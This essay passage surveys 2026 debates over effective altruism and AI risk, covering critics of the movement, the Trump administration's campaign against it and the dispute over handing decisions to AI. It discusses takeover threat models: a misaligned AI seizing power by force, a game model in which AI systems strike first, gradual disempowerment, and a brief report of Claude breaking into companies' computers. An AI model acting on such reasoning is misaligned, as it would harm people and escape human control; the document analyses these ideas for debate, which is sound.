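People can also welcome unfamiliar minds without giving one of them all the power. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book about superintelligence, compares this to the paradox of tolerance. If you want a future with many different kinds of minds, you can't give control to a mind that would use its head start to eliminate the others.

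Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but doesn't want fear to be our only response. In his essay on gentleness, he discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent 13 summers among grizzly bears in Alaska and believed he had earned their trust. In 2003 a bear killed Treadwell and his girlfriend, Amie Huguenard. Carlsmith admires the wish to meet a strange creature gently, but doesn't want us to repeat Treadwell's mistake. He wants us to stay curious about what AI systems are, and to remember that we could wrong them as well as be harmed by them.

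This is sensible partly because fear can make conflict more likely. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side should attack if it expects the other to, so a society that regarded every AI system as an invader could give even a fairly peaceful one a reason to strike first. Many gentle measures, such as keeping promises to AI systems and investigating whether they can suffer, require little sacrifice, and none of them requires giving a system power before anyone knows what its goals are.

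### MacAskill's view of coexistence

Mounk said he would regard any outcome in which AI supplanted humanity as "an unimaginable catastrophe", because as a human he has a stake in the human race. He asked whether MacAskill, with his more impartial outlook, could explain what would be wrong with such an outcome.

MacAskill gave reasons that don't depend on favouring our own species. He answered that an AI that took over despite our efforts to align it would probably care about something worthless, such as completing software engineering tasks, and would fill the future with that. It would also be willing to seize power by force. Dictatorship is bad in any case, but he thinks it is worse when the dictator is someone who would grab power from everyone else. He wouldn't want to hand civilisation to an AI that had killed millions or billions of people to get it.

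This answer is consistent with Singer's view of speciesism, because it would apply equally to a human tyrant. But it explains only why a violent or misaligned successor would be bad. It gives Mounk no reason to object if kind and happy AI systems replaced us peacefully, perhaps because people stopped having children. Someone who thinks that would still be a great loss has to value humanity for its own sake, as people value their own families or languages. A person can value humanity in this way without thinking other beings' pain matters less.

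MacAskill doesn't want humans to disappear, though he expects most beings in the long-term future to be digital. He is most attracted to a future in which humans live on an Earth that is more of an environmental paradise, while AI systems build a civilisation among the stars, where they are better suited to live. He said he was "not human hegemonic", and worries that a humans-first ideology could make conscious AI systems suffer as disenfranchised groups of people have.

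His division would give Mounk much of what he wants while taking very little from anyone else. By Bostrom's estimate, the AI civilisation would give up one star out of ten trillion by leaving the solar system to humans. Such an arrangement would be hard to maintain once digital minds greatly outnumber people and can think much faster, a problem Shulman and Bostrom also acknowledge with their own compromise.

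## Critics of the movement's power over AI

MacAskill, Hendrycks and Hanson disagree about who should inherit the future, but many outsiders want to know why such a small group has so much say in the matter. These critics disagree about how the movement uses its influence. Some, mostly on the left, think that talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm they already do. Others, including some effective altruists, think the movement is too close to the companies to restrain them, while the Trump administration thinks it restrains them too much.

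### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL". Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, expands it as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds. The extropians were an early transhumanist group who hoped to defeat death. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world soon. Cosmists hope that humans or their machines will spread through space. "Rationalism" here means the community around LessWrong.

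Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies share members, money and an idea of progress inherited from eugenics, in which more intelligent beings replace ordinary people. They place both the people who promise utopia through AGI and the people who warn of extinction in this tradition. In their view, both groups make AI companies look like the most important organisations in the world and pay little attention to people who lose a job or a loan because of biased software. Gebru and Torres would prefer that developers build systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test properly.

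Some of the history supports the critics. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed "dysgenic" pressures among them, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make this irrelevant. In 1996 he wrote to an extropian mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. The movement's membership also makes it easy to describe as an elite. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which about 69% of members were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.

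But this history can't show whether AI is dangerous. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI through their own research, and the strength of their reasons doesn't depend on anything Bostrom wrote. The label also groups together people who want opposite things. Mathur lists both Altman and Yudkowsky among the leading voices, yet Altman runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence and Yudkowsky wants governments to shut such projects down.

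The claim that AGI is good for business is easier to support. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, points out that SpaceX's pitch to investors relied heavily on the idea that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. She describes these as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings" and calls the idea hype. Investors should be suspicious of anyone who sells shares this way. Still, Ngo's argument depends on AI being much more capable than we are, not on it being conscious or knowing everything.

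Michele Loi makes a more careful version of the charge in a paper with Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch. The three accept that AI carries long-term risks and that future people matter. They object to how longtermists rank problems, partly because future lives can outweigh human rights in their calculations, and partly because those calculations favour dangers that are easy to model. They argue that human rights abuses could weaken democracy, which could make countries worse at cooperating and could leave them unable to prevent a catastrophe. They consider this path about as plausible as misaligned AI, but longtermists give it far less attention.

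This criticism is fair about the movement's spending on AI, most of which has gone to technical research, but less fair about its recent thinking. MacAskill wants the movement to work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, and "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, is about how institutions could stop serving people.

Loi and colleagues also object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because citizens then discuss only how to align it, not whether to build it. This objection doesn't apply to Ord, who wants a moratorium. Anthropic's defenders come closer to treating it as inevitable when they say that somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway.

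Finally, Loi and colleagues argue that a company can worry about extinction in public without losing money, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. A rule against chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, however, would cost the company money. This argument was more convincing when they published it in September 2025 than it is now, because a real slowdown of the kind the companies endorsed a year later would be very expensive for them. Loi and colleagues also wrote that longtermism fitted well with the politics of the current US administration, which has since declared effective altruism an enemy.

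Researchers can test whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains that it could either take attention from them or bring them more. Suppose that newspapers print 100 stories about the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present harms such as bias and deepfakes. If the total is fixed, every new story about extinction replaces one of the others. But if a warning about extinction makes editors more interested in AI generally, they might print 200 stories the next year, with 100 about present harms, a smaller share than before (50% instead of 80%) but a larger number.

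Häggström describes two early studies from 2023. One found that AI ethics, the field that studies present harms, received substantially more attention and resources over the rest of the year after two open letters about extreme risks that spring, though ChatGPT might have caused the increase even without the letters. The other, an experiment, found that people became more willing to support action on AI ethics after reading about AI safety concerns.

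In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a much larger test, consisting of three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI. Those who saw headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. In every group, people were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

So the distraction charge looks wrong about public opinion, but it could still be right about scarcer things, such as lawmakers' time. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 suggests that lawmakers can address both present harms and large-scale risks, because it regulates AI used in hiring and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks. The charge could also be right about talent. A graduate who might have studied algorithmic discrimination may choose AI safety because the fellowships are in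 that field.

Häggström, who openly sides more with AI safety, noticed that demands for the other field to keep quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists. He adds that they rarely explain why they think the danger isn't real. Meredith Whittaker, for example, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Money spent on the danger is wasted if she is right, even if it distracts nobody, but some distraction may be worth it if she is wrong. The charge of distraction was meant to avoid the question of whether the danger is real, but it can't be settled without answering that question.

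In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues raised the concern that AI safety researchers form a closed community whose forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions reinforce each other. A student might learn about AI risk on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win a prize judged by forum members, and then cite other members in a paper. The movement has tough internal critics, such as Grace and Garfinkel, but Garfinkel complained that people had chosen careers based on arguments that hardly anyone had checked, as you would expect in the kind of community Ahmed and her colleagues describe.

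### Whether the movement is too close to the companies

Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is also too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Torres, who thinks the movement is a cult, agrees that it has close ties to the AI industry. Torres (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says its share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars.

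Torres's main evidence that this is dangerous is Bankman-Fried. Prominent effective altruists repeated the story that he lived modestly when he was flying on private jets and living in a $35 million penthouse. Torres says they lied, but the evidence shows only that the story was false, not that they knew it was. Torres also criticises the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism for spending about $18.5 million on a grand country house near Oxford for events. The Bankman-Fried case shows that people who pride themselves on careful reasoning failed to ask obvious questions about a man who was paying for their projects, but none of this evidence shows that Anthropic is another FTX.

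Some effective altruists have the same worry about Anthropic's money. One compared it on the movement's forum to drug companies' funding of research. A laboratory that depends on a drug company may do honest work for years, but it becomes less able to say that the company's drug doesn't work. An AI safety group that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff may similarly struggle to say that governments should restrain Anthropic, even if the donors never ask for anything.

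Nobody has to change their mind for this to happen. Suppose that ten groups work on AI safety. Eight test models or do technical research, and two campaign to stop companies from building superintelligence. If the new donors like the eight and make them five times as large, the campaigners shrink from a fifth of the field to about a twentieth:

2 ÷ (8 × 5 + 2) = 4.8%

People's beliefs haven't changed, but a politician who asks the field for advice will now mostly hear from people whose work assumes that the companies will keep developing AI.

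American tax law has a similar effect. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, but charities may do only limited lobbying. Gifts to groups that mainly lobby aren't deductible, and money in a donor-advised fund generally has to go to charities. An Anthropic employee can therefore use such a fund to pay for research, but may have to use already-taxed money to pay for a campaign to regulate Anthropic.

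Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) more broadly accuses the movement of increasingly giving its money to other effective altruists rather than to distant strangers. That is a reasonable description of many AI grants, which pay for fellowships and conferences, but not of the movement's giving as a whole. A week after the article appeared, Coefficient Giving committed another $3.5 billion to the health programmes that GiveWell recommends.

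The best reply to the charge of capture is that people with ties to the movement have repeatedly acted against the companies. Toner voted to dismiss Altman. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take such shares away. In the same year the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, sponsored a Californian bill, which OpenAI opposed, that would have made developers liable for some catastrophes.

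Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. Many owned shares that were about to become very valuable, and a slowdown would probably have lowered their value. The signatories can't all be effective altruists, but they are the sort of people who Williams fears have become too comfortable.

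These examples show that the ties don't prevent criticism, but not that the movement can restrain a company. Altman returned within five days, California's governor vetoed the bill, and President Trump rejected a slowdown. Most of this happened before Anthropic's shares started trading, so it is weak evidence of how grantees will behave once they depend on that money. A good test would be whether Anthropic's employees give to groups that want the company to stop.

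### The Trump administration's campaign

In September 2026, when AI companies and their employees were calling for slower AI development, the Trump administration targeted effective altruism. The Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. A second post showed the president with his fist raised and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, as saying that the push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to make the US military submit.

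Trump went further. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", likened them to the investigation into his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

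Shyam Sankar made the case at more length in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (The Free Press, 2026). He is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, so he has an interest in the outcome. He compares effective altruists to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group who claim special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply. He says they want to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. He also objects to a morality that puts neither one's country nor one's species first.

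The critics have a serious point about democracy, since nobody elected Coefficient Giving and it has spent a lot of money training people who go on to advise governments. Loi and colleagues, who have little else in common with Sankar, give an example. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Heinrich had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which makes the example less striking. But voters are entitled to know who pays for their senators' advisers, including those paid for by AI companies, which have much more money.

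The administration also argues that a slowdown would let China win the AI race. That is a good reason to want an agreement that includes China, but not a good reason to dismiss the danger if it is real, because an American AI that nobody could control would be no better for Americans than a Chinese one. Trump gave the audience no reason to believe his prediction about robots.

The campaign also exaggerates what the movement is. Curi and Caputo obtained a memo by one of Trump's political advisers that was circulating in the White House (*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026). The adviser accuses effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The first accusation is half true, because effective altruists count foreigners and citizens equally, so the Americans among them usually give abroad, where $3,000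 might save a life. The adviser also names Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the movement. Torres calls Amodei one of the very first effective altruists, but Amodei insists that he isn't an effective altruist.

Olvera (2026) defends the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* by listing work that has nothing to do with AI. GiveWell estimates that its work has saved about 340,000 lives. The movement's donors also paid for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, and for campaigns to ban the pesticides that people in poor farming countries often use to kill themselves. Olvera, a former diplomat, says that most people she knows in AI safety work on practical matters such as cybersecurity and stopping smugglers from evading export controls on chips. Stopping the smugglers helps keep America ahead of China, which the administration says it wants.

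She also argues that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone are a loud minority. From conversations, she suspects that some of them privately believe the chance is smaller but sound certain to get people to act, which would be a serious fault if true. But this is less reassuring for the administration than it may seem, because Ord is not in that minority and his estimate was still one in ten.

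Most Americans don't seem to think the danger is a hoax. In the *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. If the poll is right, well over 150 million American adults hold a view that the administration attributes to a fringe group, while Giving What We Can has about 11,000 pledgers worldwide. Forlini also writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began.

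The poll can't show that the risk is real, because the public could be wrong. It also doesn't refute David Sacks's argument that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors created the alarm, since a few people with money can persuade millions. But other facts count against his theory. Donors didn't cause Claude to break into real companies' computers. Kanchwala (2026) also notes in *'Attempted Coup'* that Sankar's and Trump's attacks came after several AI researchers had resigned over safety, and people don't usually give up well-paid jobs to generate publicity for someone else.

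### Criticism of the people and criticism of the argument

Most of these criticisms are about effective altruists, not about AI. AI could still take control of the world even if the movement is elitist, captured by companies and badly wrong about shrimp welfare. The second species argument could also fail for reasons unrelated to the character of the movement's members, such as AI systems never developing large-scale goals.

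The character of the people matters for some purposes. A donor needs to know whether a group will tell the truth about the company that made its funders rich. Character also matters when judging the estimates. Ord's 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement, so a reader who can't check it has to decide how far to trust him. That he and most of the people he talks to belong to the same small community is relevant to that decision. Someone who finds this troubling should give the figure less weight and examine the premises more closely.

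Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, criticises the movement's reasoning itself. He is a writer with friends in the movement, and he says they have at least as much integrity as he does. He thinks they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model. A forecaster may carefully lower a probability from 80% to 60% without asking whether a probability is the right thing to want, or whether a nurse, a historian or a person from another culture might see something the calculation leaves out.

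People in the movement sometimes doubt their models. Ord's paper on the particle accelerator was about this, and Lifland allowed for an error of up to a hundredfold when he compared AI with bed nets. But both dealt with doubt about one number by adding another, and Rao is asking the movement to accept that some things can't be compared this way. His objection weakens the ranking of AI above malaria much more than the claim that AI is dangerous, which doesn't depend on comparing the two.

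Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* makes a moral objection from the right. It defends the ordinary preference for people close to us against the view that all sentient beings have an equal claim on us, wherever and whenever they live. Many people will agree, but you don't have to care about strangers, shrimp or future generations to worry about AI takeover, because a takeover would also affect your own children. As Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case implies, a president who cared only about living Americans would have good reason to reduce the danger.

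### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever willingly give up control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited anonymous sources in reporting that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told her that this expectation is extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who holds it welcomes it.

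The argument for handing control to AI starts from cases like self-driving cars. If a car drives more safely than you do, it is hard to defend driving yourself when other people are on the road. Supporters think the same will be true of medicine and disaster prevention, and that people would then die if we refused to hand over control.

Mills also collected statements by Amodei. In February, Amodei told an interviewer that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will really want to turn decisions over to AI, once society has had time to adapt. That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should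 stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rival executives disagreed. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He often supports letting AI finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug, but he distinguished this from letting it rule. Axios stood by Mills's report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

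Most of those remarks fit his distinction, but the one about the economy doesn't, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. He offered that remark only as one possibility, and added that the AI systems' judgement might come from human values.

The harder problem is that AI could end up governing by being given one task after another. A city might let AI drive its buses, then write the timetable because it knows where the passengers are. Later, the city might let it decide which districts lose their service when money is short. That last decision is political, but it may look like a small step from writing the timetable. Gradual disempowerment would work this way, without anyone involved having to believe in handing over control.

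Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. It is a fair point, since Meta and OpenAI are also building agents to do more and more work without supervision. It applies to Anthropic too. Amodei said there may need to be limits on how independently AI builds the next generation of AI, but Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, and some of that code helps to develop Claude's successor.
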